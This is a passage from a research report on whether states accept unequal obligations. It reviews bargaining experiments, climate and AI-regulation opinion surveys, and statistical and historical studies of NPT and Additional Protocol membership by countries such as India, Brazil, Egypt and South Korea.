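*Fair is Fair* (Kertzer and Rathbun, 2015) comes closer to studying actual governments by combining a laboratory bargaining experiment with archival research on British, French and German diplomacy between the world wars. It builds on psychological evidence that some people care more than others about what their counterparts receive. If negotiators differ in this way, two governments in the same position could respond differently to the same unequal offer, and the average result of an experiment would not reliably predict either response. Archival research can show how particular diplomats reasoned, but it cannot hold threats and interests constant as a laboratory experiment can.

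There is some evidence that traits measured in games carry over to opinions about treaties. *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, by Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues, found that more patient people were more likely to prefer treaties with larger numbers of countries. But patience differs from a dislike of inequality, and nobody in the ultimatum game had to decide on a treaty.

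### Voters and the sharing of climate costs

Survey researchers have asked about treaties directly, mostly on climate change. Bechtel and Scheve (2013), in *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*, used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between two imagined agreements with randomly chosen features and researchers estimate how much each feature changes the chance that people choose an agreement. According to the 2012 working paper, *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation*, 8,500 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States each made four such choices.

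Cost had the largest effect. When the cost of an agreement rose from 0.5% to 1% of national income (about $107 a month for an average American household), support fell by 10 percentage points. Further cost increases reduced support at roughly the same rate.

The rule for sharing the cost between countries had a smaller effect on support. The least popular rule was that only rich countries should pay. Support was about 5 to 7 points higher if countries paid in proportion to their emissions, and the gain was similar if rich countries paid more than poor ones. Each agreement listed the cost to the respondent's own household separately, so respondents were not just trying to pay less themselves.

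Respondents also preferred sharing the cost by past emissions to having only rich countries pay. Bechtel and Scheve point out that poor countries would contribute almost the same under both rules, since rich countries produced nearly all past emissions. This comparison therefore comes close to the test of changing the reason for a rule while leaving the payoffs alone. If respondents understood that the contributions would be so similar, they were reacting to the principle behind the burden. But they may not have understood this, and may simply have liked the sound of a rule under which everyone pays something.

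Respondents in the earlier survey did not insist on identical duties. A more recent survey, *Perceptions and underpinnings of climate justice demands*, also found wide support for placing the burden on wealthier countries and the largest emitters. This fits Tannenwald's claim that people tolerate unequal rules when the difference has a principled basis.

Bechtel and Scheve also varied how many countries took part. Compared with 20 countries, support was 9 points higher with 80 and 15 points higher with 160. People might want more countries to join because the agreement would work better, or because they dislike contributing when others do not. To separate these motives, Bechtel and Scheve compared different kinds of respondent.

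Among people who strongly favoured climate cooperation, increasing the number of countries in an agreement from 20 to 160 raised support by 20 points, compared with 9 points among those who did not. This suggests that effectiveness was part of the reason, since the people who most wanted lower emissions cared most about participation. To measure the other motive, the survey included a game in which respondents said how much of a possible gift-card prize they would give another winner for each amount that person might give them. Those who matched the other person's generosity most closely were almost twice as sensitive to the number of countries in an agreement.

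Respondents also wanted some assurance that countries would comply. They preferred monitoring by an independent commission to governments monitoring themselves. Low penalties for missing a target made an agreement more popular in France and Germany but not in the other two countries, and high penalties reduced support in all four.

### Whether other countries' behaviour matters

Other researchers doubt that voters pay much attention to what foreign governments do. Bechtel and Scheve report that Tingley and Tomz found people unwilling to make their own energy use depend on other countries' behaviour, although they would support economic sanctions. Aklin and Mildenberger argue in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that climate politics is mainly a conflict over who wins and who loses, and that free-riding by other countries has received too much emphasis. Gampfer, Bernauer and Kachi ran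 conjoint experiments in the United States and Germany for *Obtaining public support for North-South climate funding*, which later researchers count among the studies that give other countries' policies little weight.

For *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022) surveyed 6,000 people in France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Half considered a carbon tax introduced by their own country alone, and half considered the same tax when other major economies introduced one too. Only the other countries' effort differed between the two groups, much as in the cleaner test of unequal duties.

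Support for the tax was 53% when the country acted alone and 59% when others acted too. The six-point difference is evidence that unequal effort reduces support for a policy to some extent. But sceptics can also cite these results, because if nobody turned against the tax when others joined, about nine in ten of those who supported it then would also have supported it if their country had acted alone.

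Bechtel and colleagues then tested whether people cared about fairness or results. They told some respondents that most experts expected the policy to prevent most of the damage from climate change, and told others that it would prevent only a little. Other countries' participation raised support for the effective policy from 57% to 62% but made almost no difference to support for the ineffective one.

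A single motive does not easily explain these results. If people resented carrying a burden alone, they should have preferred that others share it even when the policy was weak. People who cared only about results had less reason to want others to take part once experts had said that the policy would work. Perhaps people mind unequal burdens mainly when they think the effort is worth making.

A second experiment used a conjoint design with about 8,000 people, this time including Americans, and separately varied the costs to the respondent's own country and to others. A very high domestic cost reduced support by 25 points when other countries paid very little, and by 21 points when they also paid a great deal. The unequal division of costs therefore accounted for about a sixth of the lost support, and the high domestic cost accounted for the rest.

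Respondents gave extra support to agreements in which both sides paid exactly the same. But when the costs differed, it made little or no difference which side paid more. The complaint of unequal treatment usually rests on the assumption that people object more to being worse off than to being better off, and these respondents did not show that pattern. They also did not seem to worry about relative gains, which would have led them to welcome higher costs for other countries. Instead, they disliked those costs about a third as much as their own. Bechtel and colleagues suggest that some felt sympathy for people abroad, or expected pressure to match their sacrifice.

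Cost also mattered most in a survey unrelated to climate. *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States* asked 1,751 Americans in 2021 to choose between global vaccination agreements. Raising the cost from $1 to $20 per household cut support by 18 points, even though $20 is much less than the climate costs in the other surveys.

Costs and norms can also influence the same person. In *Interests, Norms, and Support for the Provision of Global Public Goods*, Bechtel, Genovese and Scheve (2017) matched respondents' jobs to pollution data for their industries. They found that both industry costs and social norms help explain support for climate policy.

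### Surveys on limits for AI

A comparable experiment on AI would keep the limit on the respondent's country fixed and vary whether a rival country faced the same limit. None of the 2025 and 2026 surveys found for this report did this, though some cover related topics.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports the largest of these studies, conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between imagined regulations that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People were 12 points more likely to choose a regulation if it put safety first, but only about 3 points more likely if it was international rather than national.

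That small advantage did not appear in the two countries with the most advanced AI industries. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. If people in leading countries mainly feared that their own country would be restrained while its rivals were not, they should have favored international rules more than others did, because those rules could restrain the rivals too.

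This is only a hint, because respondents may have understood "international" differently, for example as a rule that binds China and the United States equally, or as a loss of national control to a foreign body. People who generally favoured international cooperation, even if it meant giving up some sovereignty, also most preferred international rules for AI. Lundgren and Tallberg think the reluctance in China and the United States may reflect the two countries' competitive positions. A country that is ahead might well dislike a common rule even if its rivals had to obey it.

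An American survey, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), asked whether people supported government regulation that slows AI development, and a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI systems smarter than humans. The ban would apply to every country, while the regulation might apply only to the United States. But the proposals also differ in severity and in what they restrict, so comparing the answers would not show how much people care whether rivals are bound too. Neither question mentions that another country might cheat.

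Surveys of specialists could be more useful than surveys of the public, since specialists are more likely to influence a government's position. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends asking AI experts in the United States and China what they think the risks are and which measures against them look most promising. Their answers would show whether the two groups want similar things. To test whether they would accept unequal duties, the survey would also have to present versions of an agreement that bind one country more than the other.

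The climate results are a doubtful substitute for evidence about AI. A country that taxes carbon when its rivals do not may lose some business, but it does not usually expect them to become a greater security threat as a result. A government that limits its own AI development could fear that rivals will use their more advanced AI against it. Participation by rivals might therefore have a much larger effect for AI than the six points found for a carbon tax, and the reason could be security rather than fairness.

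### From respondents to governments

A conjoint experiment makes people choose between two agreements, so it can show which terms they prefer but not whether they would rather have no agreement. Bechtel and Scheve partly dealt with this by also asking how respondents would vote on each agreement in a referendum. But respondents gave up nothing by answering "against" and did not have to pay the higher energy bill if they answered "in favour".

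Governments also decide differently from individuals. Several ministries may have to agree, a legislature may have to ratify the treaty, and an industry that stands to lose may have more influence than a much larger number of mildly supportive voters. A six-point change in opinion could settle a close referendum, but few treaties are decided by referendum. Leaders can also shape public opinion. For example, a leader who already opposes a treaty can tell voters that it is unfair.

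## Statistical studies of who joins nuclear agreements

Nearly every government has had to decide whether to join the NPT, and most have also had to decide whether to accept the Additional Protocol. Researchers can look for what distinguishes the states that accepted from those that refused, or early joiners from late ones. These studies provide evidence about real decisions with high stakes, but the conditions states faced were not randomly assigned.

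### How often complaining states refuse

The Non-Aligned Movement, founded in 1961, is a group of countries that wanted to stay independent of the American and Soviet blocs. It complains that the nuclear order is unequal. *Non-Aligned Movement (NAM)*, a profile by the American nonproliferation organization NTI, lists many statements in which the Movement criticized the slow pace of disarmament and defended its members' right to peaceful nuclear technology. If this grievance usually made states refuse to join nuclear agreements, refusals should be common among the Movement's members, which a simple count can check.

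The Non-Aligned Movement has 121 members, according to its *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Uganda* (2025) and NTI. (The regional totals in its *Delegate's Handbook* (2025) add up to 120, probably because they omit South Sudan, a recent member.) India, Pakistan and South Sudan, 2.5% of the members, have never joined the NPT. Adding North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, raises the share to 3.3%. *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* (Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball, 2025) still includes North Korea in its count of 191 parties.

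Of the 74 other states, counting all UN members and the Holy See, only Israel (1.4%) has never joined. The difference between 2.5% and 1.4% means very little, since it would almost disappear if South Sudan joined.

The Additional Protocol divides states more evenly. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) lists 143 states with one in force at the end of 2024. Matching that list with NTI's shows that 41 of the Movement's 121 members, or 34%, had none in force. Ten of the 41 had signed one.

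The five nuclear-weapon states and countries outside the NPT have different duties, so it makes sense to leave them out when comparing members with other countries.

| NPT members without nuclear weapons | Number | No protocol in force | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the Non-Aligned Movement | 117 | 38 | 32.5% |
| Outside the Movement | 68 | 10 | 14.7% |
| Outside both the Movement and the European Union | 42 | 10 | 23.8% |

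Members of the Movement are more than twice as likely as other countries to lack a protocol. But the second row includes 26 EU countries that share a single protocol through Euratom, the European nuclear authority, so they did not make 26 independent decisions. Without them, the gap shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. It would disappear if four more of the remaining 42 countries lacked a protocol.

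At least 117 members of the Movement have joined the NPT, and 80 have accepted the Additional Protocol, which provides for wider inspections. The complaint is therefore a very poor predictor of staying out of the treaty and a weak predictor of refusing wider inspections. Most members accept the duties anyway, though the complaint may still have affected some countries' decisions.

### What a bloc's statement measures

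Membership of the Non-Aligned Movement is a crude measure of whether a country considers the rules unfair. Iran delivered the Movement's statements at the 2015 NPT review conference, and Indonesia did so at a preparatory meeting in 2019. Indonesia has had an additional protocol in force since 1999. Iran signed one in 2003 and applied it provisionally from 2016 to 2021, but has never brought it into force. The position the two countries shared cannot explain this difference.

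The Movement decides by consensus, which according to NTI requires substantial agreement but not unanimity. A government that cares mainly about debt or Palestine may go along with a paragraph on nuclear weapons to avoid losing goodwill. A country with no nuclear industry also risks little by complaining. Some countries that complain, such as Brazil, don't belong to the Movement.

The bloc's rules also make the nine-point gap hard to interpret. Members should not belong to a multilateral military alliance formed as part of a great-power conflict. They are therefore less likely than other countries to have an American security guarantee, and the United States may have less influence over them. Either difference could make them slower to accept inspections, even if they had no complaint about fairness.

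The 38 include Egypt and Saudi Arabia, but also very small countries such as Dominica, Grenada and the Maldives. Seven of the ten holdouts outside the Movement are Pacific island states. In very small countries, a missing protocol may only mean that nobody in the government has had time to deal with it.

### Joining when others seem likely to comply

In *Membership*, a chapter of his book *Signing Away the Bomb*, Kaplow (2022) offers an explanation that does not depend on fairness. He argues that states face an assurance problem, because they hesitate to give up nuclear weapons unless they expect others to do the same. They are reassured by signs that the regime works, which Kaplow looks for in the number of states that have already joined, the strength of verification, the effectiveness of enforcement and the history of cooperation. He tests the argument on NPT membership data and uses archival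 documents to examine the decisions of Australia and Switzerland.

He finds that changes in how effective the regime appeared explain states' decisions to join better than American pressure does. American pressure does not easily explain why the pattern of membership changed over time.

Kaplow's argument also challenges a common view that stricter agreements attract fewer members. If a state worries mainly that its neighbours will cheat, stronger inspections make the treaty more attractive, even though the state must accept them too. Only the non-nuclear members have to accept inspections, so stronger ones widen the gap between their duties and those of the five nuclear powers. If resentment of that gap were the main influence on joining, stronger verification should have put states off. On Kaplow's account, it should have attracted them, because a non-nuclear state also worries about its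 non-nuclear rivals, which face the same inspections.

Kaplow's earlier paper, *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, applies the same reasoning to states that have already joined. A state finds compliance worthwhile only if enough other members comply. Suppose a state's threshold is 80%. It complies while it expects 90% of members to comply, but starts to cheat if it learns of several violations and lowers its estimate to 70%. Members are therefore more likely to comply when the agreement has a good compliance record, and violations can lead to more violations even if the rules stay the same.

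Kaplow tests this with data on violations of the nuclear regime and reports strong support. He also expects the effect of a record to depend on the quality of inspections, since a long period without discovered violations is less reassuring if inspectors would probably have missed any that occurred.

A leader can have the same doubt. In 1999, American senators who opposed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions, argued that it would be too hard to verify and would do little to constrain other countries. They worried that the treaty would restrain the United States while others cheated.

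Kaplow uses "reciprocity" to mean only that one state's compliance depends on that of others. He deliberately leaves fairness out of the concept, though he says it would be consistent with his theory. This limits what his results can show about resentment. A non-nuclear state might see the nuclear powers' failure to disarm as a broken promise and become less willing to comply itself. Kaplow allows that the conduct of particular states may matter more than the number of compliant members. A poor record among other members could therefore reduce a state's compliance by making it feel exposed, cheated, or both.

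The effect of the regime's reputation is also hard to separate from other changes at the time. In the early 1990s South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons and joined the NPT, which helped persuade other African holdouts. France and China joined in 1992, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. The treaty looked stronger, but the Cold War had also just ended, so a state that joined in those years may have been responding to the treaty's success or to a safer world. The archival cases help because they can show what officials worried about, though Australia and Switzerland are unlike the developing countries that complain most.

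### The timing of decisions

Almost every state now belongs to the NPT, so researchers can learn little about reluctance to join from current membership. The date each state joined is more informative, because a state that waited 25 years was presumably less eager than one that signed at once. In McGill University's *Leaders and laggards* (2004), Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar examine when and why countries sign. Later researchers group their paper with accounts that emphasize security and economic concerns.

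Studies of timing usually compare the states that join in a given year with all those that could have joined but did not. Researchers can then check whether an event made the remaining states more or less willing to join. One such event came in September 2008, when the supplier countries exempted India from the rules on nuclear trade. The exemption increased the inequality between India and NPT members without adding to any member's duties. Tannenwald expected grievances over such inequality to make members refuse further obligations.

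The IAEA's signing dates allow a rough test of whether the exemption slowed signing. Of the 117 NPT members now in the Non-Aligned Movement, 55 had signed an Additional Protocol before the exemption, and 34 of the other 62 had signed by the end of 2024. Before the exemption, about 6% of the members that had not yet signed did so each year, compared with about 5% afterwards. Some slowdown was likely anyway, because the most willing states tend to sign first.

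India's exemption did not stop members from accepting new inspections, but it may have delayed some of them. A count of signatures also gives Lesotho the same weight as Egypt. Many of the later signatories have little nuclear activity to inspect, so they gave up less than a country planning to enrich uranium would have. A better test would give more weight to countries with nuclear industries and compare those that protested against the exemption with similar countries that did not.

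How to interpret these decisions also depends on whether the NPT restrains its members. If it doesn't, high membership only shows that states will accept an unequal rule that doesn't restrain them. Ford thinks many governments joined to affirm a decision they had already made to forgo nuclear weapons. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for the tendency of states with little interest in the bomb to join, and still found that NPT members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. If they are right, many countries accepted unequal terms that did constrain them.

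### Measuring discontent through speeches

Barnum and Lo (2020), in *Is the NPT unraveling?*, came closer than the studies above to measuring dissatisfaction itself. They analysed statements at NPT review conferences, where countries set out their positions, to test pessimists' argument that nuclear and non-nuclear states increasingly wanted different things from the treaty and that it might fall apart as a result.

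They used Wordfish, a method that researchers often apply to election manifestos. It places texts along a single line according to how often they use different words. For country i and word j, the model's expected number of uses is:

λ_ij = exp(α_i + ψ_j + β_j·ω_i)

The term α_i adjusts for the length of the country's statement, and ψ_j for how common the word is overall. The country's position is ω_i, and β_j measures how strongly the use of the word depends on that position. If β_j is 0.5 for "disarmament", a country at position 2 would be expected to use the word about 2.7 times as often as a country at position 0 in a statement of similar length. The computer estimates the four sets of numbers together from the word counts, so researchers don't have to decide first which words express discontent.

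Barnum and Lo's results cast doubt on the claim that the two groups were drifting apart. This is some evidence against the idea that resentment had been building steadily since the Cold War. However, the distance between the groups could have been stable but large, and members could remain dissatisfied for decades without their speeches changing much.

A country's position on the scale can also have several explanations. Two countries may use different words because one resents the treaty, or because one is more interested in reactors and the other in disarmament. A country can also complain strongly in a public speech to please its allies. Barnum and Lo studied divergence between groups, and did not study whether the countries with the most critical statements later refused inspections.

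More recently, researchers writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) applied the same method, Wordfish, to 184 speeches by governments and civil society groups at meetings on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans these weapons for all its members. But countries that reject the treaty might not attend. No NATO member came to the March 2025 meeting, even as an observer, so the speeches could not show how NATO governments' views had changed since the earlier meetings.

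States also send delegations of very different sizes to NPT conferences. In *Variation in delegation size in multilateral diplomacy*, Onderco (2019) found that the median delegation at review conferences had between two and four members, depending on the year, while the United States sent 58 people in 1995. Several committees often meet at once, so a delegation of three cannot follow everything. In 1995, Venezuela was the first to propose extending the treaty for a limited term instead of permanently, but its three delegates could not lobby for the idea effectively.

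Wealthier countries and those with larger nuclear programmes tended to send more people to NPT meetings. Onderco concludes that economic and security interests explain participation better than concern for a global public good. He also found that countries with smaller delegations were more likely to take part in negotiations on the ban treaty. They might have felt excluded from the NPT's meetings and looked for a forum where they had more influence. But many countries with large delegations were nuclear powers or their allies, which had other reasons to stay away from talks on banning nuclear weapons. The resulting treaty also requires its members to accept IAEA safeguards, so taking part in the talks was not a refusal of a security duty.

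The outcome of a review conference is an even less reliable measure of general discontent. War on the Rocks reports that the 2026 conference ended in May without an agreed document, the third such failure in a row. The immediate obstacle was reportedly a dispute over whether to single out Iran's noncompliance, as the United States insisted. Because agreement requires consensus, a conflict between a few governments can make the whole membership look more divided than it is.

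### How the data could hide an effect

In *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, Herzog (2025) sorts the existing explanations into five groups: national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits that come with the treaty, and domestic politics. Kaplow's argument belongs mostly with security, since it concerns what a state can expect from potential rivals. A sense of unfairness is not one of the five groups, though it might influence states through norms, or through voters and officials at home. Herzog thinks researchers still need to work carefully to decide between the explanations, and several may operate at once.

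None of the studies discussed here measures each government's perception of unfairness and tests whether it predicts refusal. Barnum and Lo come close to measuring that perception, and Kaplow studies joining and compliance. The historical volume *Negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* says that little is known about why various middle and small powers joined despite the treaty's discriminatory nature.

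American pressure could hide a real effect of resentment on whether states join a treaty. Suppose that, without pressure, 90% of contented states would join but only 60% of resentful ones would. If the United States then persuaded three-quarters of the resentful holdouts, membership would be 90% in both groups. A researcher without a good measure of pressure would conclude that resentment made no difference, when the United States had in fact overcome it, perhaps with considerable effort.

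The United States has put a lot of effort into the NPT. Before the 1995 decision on extending the treaty, American officials approached governments thousands of times, involved the vice president and several cabinet secretaries, and arranged flights and hotels for Pacific island leaders. Kaplow's finding that pressure does not explain changes in membership over time does not settle this problem, because pressure could be fairly steady from year to year and still fall most heavily on the countries that resisted most.

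The choice of which states to study can also hide an effect. Studies of members' behaviour leave out countries that objected so strongly that they never joined. If India's objections kept it out, for example, a study of members' compliance would miss the clearest case. The remaining states would differ less in how unfair they thought the treaty was, so any link between that view and their behaviour would be harder to find.

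Negotiators also anticipate objections when they set terms. The NPT's drafters offered non-nuclear states something in return, and the Additional Protocol is voluntary. Harsher terms might have led many more countries to refuse, but membership data cover only treaties that were proposed. High acceptance of the existing bargain is therefore weak evidence that states would accept a more unequal one.

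A more direct study could take the statements each country made before deciding whether to accept a protocol and score them for complaints about unequal treatment. It could then compare otherwise similar countries and measure how much pressure or compensation each received. It would still miss governments that resent the rules but keep quiet because they depend on the countries that wrote them.

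## Nuclear case histories of refusal and acceptance

Unlike a count of signatures, the history of a single country can show what its government said before deciding whether to join the NPT, and what else had changed by the time it changed its mind. If a country joined while the treaty was as unequal as ever, inequality alone had not been keeping it out.

### India's refusal to join

India's leaders have long called the NPT discriminatory, and Tannenwald reports that they give this as a reason both for refusing to join and for building nuclear weapons. India has offered to sign only if the treaty commits the five nuclear-weapon states to a timetable for eliminating their arsenals. Gibbons and Herzog (2022) explain in *Durable institution under fire?* that Indian critics also call the treaty "nuclear apartheid", by which they mean that it denies states technology, status and security on the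 basis of race.

India also had strong security reasons to keep the option of a bomb. It lost a border war to China in 1962, China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, and Pakistan later began a weapons programme. After India's nuclear tests of May 1998, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee wrote to President Clinton and justified them mainly by the threat from those two neighbours. Later that year Jaswant Singh, who soon became foreign minister, published an essay titled "Against Nuclear Apartheid". The same government used both explanations, so we cannot tell from its statements which one mattered more.

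India's response to treaties with equal wording is more revealing. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all parties from testing nuclear weapons. Egeland (2017) writes in *The Road to Prohibition* that India opposed it, "at least officially", because it did not require anyone to reduce their arsenal. The negotiating conference in Geneva required consensus, so India could block the text there. Australia's ambassador to the United Nations then took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it without India's agreement. The treaty still cannot take effect until India ratifies it.

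The test ban set the same rule for every country, but it was a heavier burden on India, which had carried out one test, than on the five nuclear powers, which had carried out about two thousand between them. India's objection therefore fits its complaint about inequality, but it also protected India's option to test, which it used 20 months later.

In 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for all its members. India and the other eight nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations. India thus turned down a treaty with identical duties for every member, but joining without China and Pakistan, which also stayed out, would have left it disarmed beside two armed rivals. Only an offer in which the others disarm too would properly test India's complaint, and nobody has made one.

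### Argentina and Brazil change their minds

In the 1960s and 1970s Argentine and Brazilian diplomats attacked the NPT as "the disarmament of the disarmed". They also resented how the superpowers had written it. Gibbons and Herzog quote a Brazilian diplomat who took part in the Geneva talks as saying that "there were no negotiations", because the Americans and Soviets brought a joint draft that their allies already supported.

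Both countries had other reasons to refuse. They were rivals, and each was learning to enrich uranium, a process that can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb. Membership would have opened all of a country's nuclear work to inspectors, with no guarantee that its rival would join.

The rivalry between Argentina and Brazil eased before either joined the NPT. They signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, when both still had military governments. Argentina told Brazil in 1983 that it had succeeded in enriching uranium, and Brazil told Argentina of its own success in 1987. In 1991 they created a joint agency, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors check the other's sites. They also agreed to full IAEA safeguards that year. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

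The treaty was still unequal, but each country now had more confidence in its neighbour, and the balance of advantages and disadvantages had shifted. Argentine officials believed that suppliers were refusing them sensitive technology because Argentina was outside the treaty, and expected membership to win the suppliers' trust. Other agreements already placed nearly the same restrictions on Brazil, so its officials saw less to gain from joining, but Brazil also had little to give up. The decision divided the Brazilian government, and some officials later complained that it had brought no benefit.

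The complaint might have delayed both countries, which joined at least 25 years after the treaty took effect, but their rivalry and enrichment programmes could explain the delay equally well. The sequence suggests that each cared a great deal about having the same duties as its neighbour, which ABACC provided, and could tolerate duties unequal to those of the five nuclear powers.

Egeland argues that ambitious countries could seek equal standing with the major powers either by building a bomb, as India and Pakistan did, or by trying to eliminate all nuclear weapons. In the spring of 1998, Brazil formed the New Agenda Coalition with Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa and Sweden to press for nuclear disarmament. On this view, Brazil still objected to the inequality when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but had decided to oppose it as a member.

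### Gibbons on American influence

In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons attributes the treaty's wide membership mostly to the United States. She examined how Japan, Indonesia, Egypt and Cuba decided whether to join, and concluded that American influence drove their decisions rather than security, fairness or domestic economics.

Her article with Herzog describes how this influence worked. Japan hesitated to accept limits that did not bind China, which had not yet joined the treaty. Japan signed in 1970 but ratified only in 1976, after the Ford administration repeated its promise to defend Japan against nuclear and conventional attack. Indonesia showed little interest until it wanted power reactors. By then, the United States had made it harder for non-members to buy nuclear technology. Indonesia's research minister, B. J. Habibie, told parliament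 in 1978 that ratification would lead to talks on foreign aid and nuclear cooperation. South Korea ratified in 1975 after Washington threatened to cancel economic and nuclear contracts.

None of these countries got more equal terms. They joined in return for protection or technology, or to avoid punishment. But the cases do not separate American influence from the other explanations as cleanly as Gibbons's conclusion suggests. Japan was worried about its security, and the United States influenced it by offering protection. Indonesia wanted reactors, which is an economic motive. Influence may explain how Washington changed a government's calculation, but it could work only if the government cared about what Washington was offering.

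The Arms Control Association's review of *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* called it "jarring" to see the treaty as a product of American influence when so many states have persistent concerns about it. Gibbons does not dismiss those concerns. She and Herzog argue that American power is declining relative to China's and Russia's, and that complaints about fairness are the most pronounced threat to the treaty. If American pressure has been overcoming resentment, resentment should have more effect as that pressure weakens.

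Slovenia is a small example of how pressure can affect which states complain. It was an original member of the New Agenda Coalition but left almost immediately. Egeland says the United States had pressed it to leave, at a time when Slovenia wanted to join NATO. A researcher who counted only the coalition's lasting members would miss Slovenia's dissatisfaction.

### Brazil, Egypt and wider inspections

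Brazil and Egypt belong to the NPT but have not accepted the Additional Protocol. Brazil links its refusal to the nuclear-weapon states' disarmament. In its 2008 defence strategy, it ruled out any extension of the treaty's restrictions until those states had made progress on disarming. Egypt links its refusal to Israel, which has nuclear weapons and no duty to open all its sites to inspectors. Egypt makes a similar argument for staying out of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

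Brazil and Egypt also have their own reasons to resist wider inspections. Brazil enriches uranium and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine. In 2004 it argued with the IAEA over how much of its enrichment equipment inspectors could see, citing commercial secrets. Its officials also say that ABACC already provides a second set of inspectors. Egypt has a nuclear-armed neighbour and may want to keep some nuclear options open. Gibbons and Herzog also report that Egypt did work with fissile material that conflicted with its safeguards commitments, so wider inspections could be embarrassing.

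All seven founders of the New Agenda Coalition have demanded faster disarmament, but only Brazil and Egypt lack an Additional Protocol, according to the IAEA's list. Brazil is the only one of the seven that enriches uranium, and Egypt is the only one in the Middle East.

The complaint about Israel does not reliably predict refusal either. Jordan and Kuwait shared Egypt's demand in 1995 that Israel join the NPT, but both later accepted the Additional Protocol while Israel was still outside the treaty.

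Resentment could still have made the difference in Brazil and Egypt. A government that wants to keep some of its work private may be more willing to refuse when it also thinks the rule is unjust. But most countries that share either complaint have not refused, which strengthens the case that Brazil's and Egypt's particular interests mattered.

These states have also lost little by refusing the Additional Protocol. Russia is financing and building four power reactors at El-Dabaa in Egypt, even though Egypt has no protocol in place. Gibbons and Herzog describe a similar arrangement between Russia and Belarus. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, made the protocol a condition for buying enrichment technology, but for the time being it accepted membership of a regional inspection system instead. Argentina and Brazil qualified through their regional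 system, ABACC, so it is hard to know how firmly either would have held to its principle under a serious threat of losing trade.

### South Korea and the right to enrich

The NPT does not forbid enrichment, but a state that masters the process for its reactors gets much closer to being able to make a bomb. The United States has therefore tried to persuade other countries to do without it. In a 2009 nuclear trade agreement with Washington, the United Arab Emirates agreed to forgo both enrichment and reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel. Some specialists then began to call such a promise the "gold standard".

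Other countries thought the proposed limits on uranium enrichment would reserve a privilege for those that already had it. When the IAEA's board approved a fuel bank in 2010 to supply countries that might otherwise want their own enrichment plants, Iran's ambassador called it "nuclear apartheid". That year, Argentina's president, Cristina Kirchner, announced that her country would reopen an enrichment plant, and said it was recovering a right it "should never have renounced". Tannenwald counts both reactions as evidence of a widely shared grievance. But each government wanted to enrich uranium itself, so each would have objected to the limits even if it did not care about equality.

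South Korea's objection is more interesting because the country is an American ally and accepts the Additional Protocol. It wanted Washington to lift a longstanding ban on enrichment and reprocessing so that it could match Japan and compete as a nuclear supplier. In April 2013, with no compromise near, the two governments postponed the deadline for a new agreement. A leading newspaper nicknamed the American negotiator the "non-proliferation Taliban". Hahm Chaibong, who ran a research institute in Seoul, said it was unfair to deny South Korea these technologies on the grounds that it "might be like the North Koreans".

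American officials had a reason to treat South Korea and Japan differently, because South Korea had explored nuclear weapons in the 1970s. A regulator could say that the two cases were different. South Koreans could answer that forty years of good conduct should be taken into account.

In 2015 South Korea accepted a new agreement that still did not give it Japan's rights. The agreement allowed some early research on used fuel and set up a joint commission to consider enrichment and reprocessing later. South Korea gave up equal treatment for the time being in exchange for partial access and a way to ask for more. It kept asking, and in November 2025 the United States announced its support for a process leading to both technologies.

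South Korea was trying to remove an existing restriction, so this isn't really a case of a country refusing a new security duty. Tannenwald is right that the dispute shows how strongly a close ally can feel about unequal permission. But South Korea remained in the NPT and continued to accept wide-ranging inspections throughout, so its anger did not disrupt other forms of cooperation.

### India's exemption and Pakistan's veto

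In 1974 India tested a nuclear device that it had made with material and technology imported from the United States and Canada for civilian use. The United States responded by bringing together the governments that later became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In September 2008 the group exempted India from its rule against nuclear trade with countries that do not accept inspections of all their nuclear sites.

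The United States sought a nuclear deal with India to win business for its nuclear industry and build closer ties. Tannenwald reports that Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, supported the deal because it would bring more of India's sites under inspection. India kept its weapons and could continue making more, but it separated its civil sites from its military ones, opened the civil sites to inspectors, and in 2014 brought a limited Additional Protocol into force.

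India thus accepted some duties that it had refused for decades, even though the NPT remained as unequal as before. Its acceptance fits the fairness account, because Indian leaders saw the exemption as correcting an old injustice. It also fits self-interest, because India gained access to fuel and reactors and gave up very little. Either way, the change came from better terms for India alone, which created a new inequality for everyone else.

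Pakistan asked for the same exemption and did not get it. It then announced that it would block talks on a treaty to end the production of fissile material, citing discrimination and its own security. The talks would be held in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, so any one member can stop them.

The timing fits poorly with the claim that the exemption caused the veto. Pakistan had insisted since the 1990s that any such treaty should cover existing stocks, where it thought India was ahead. In May 2009, eight months after the exemption, it joined a consensus to open negotiations, and only later prevented them from starting. The conference had also produced no treaty since the 1996 test ban, partly because of disputes between other members.

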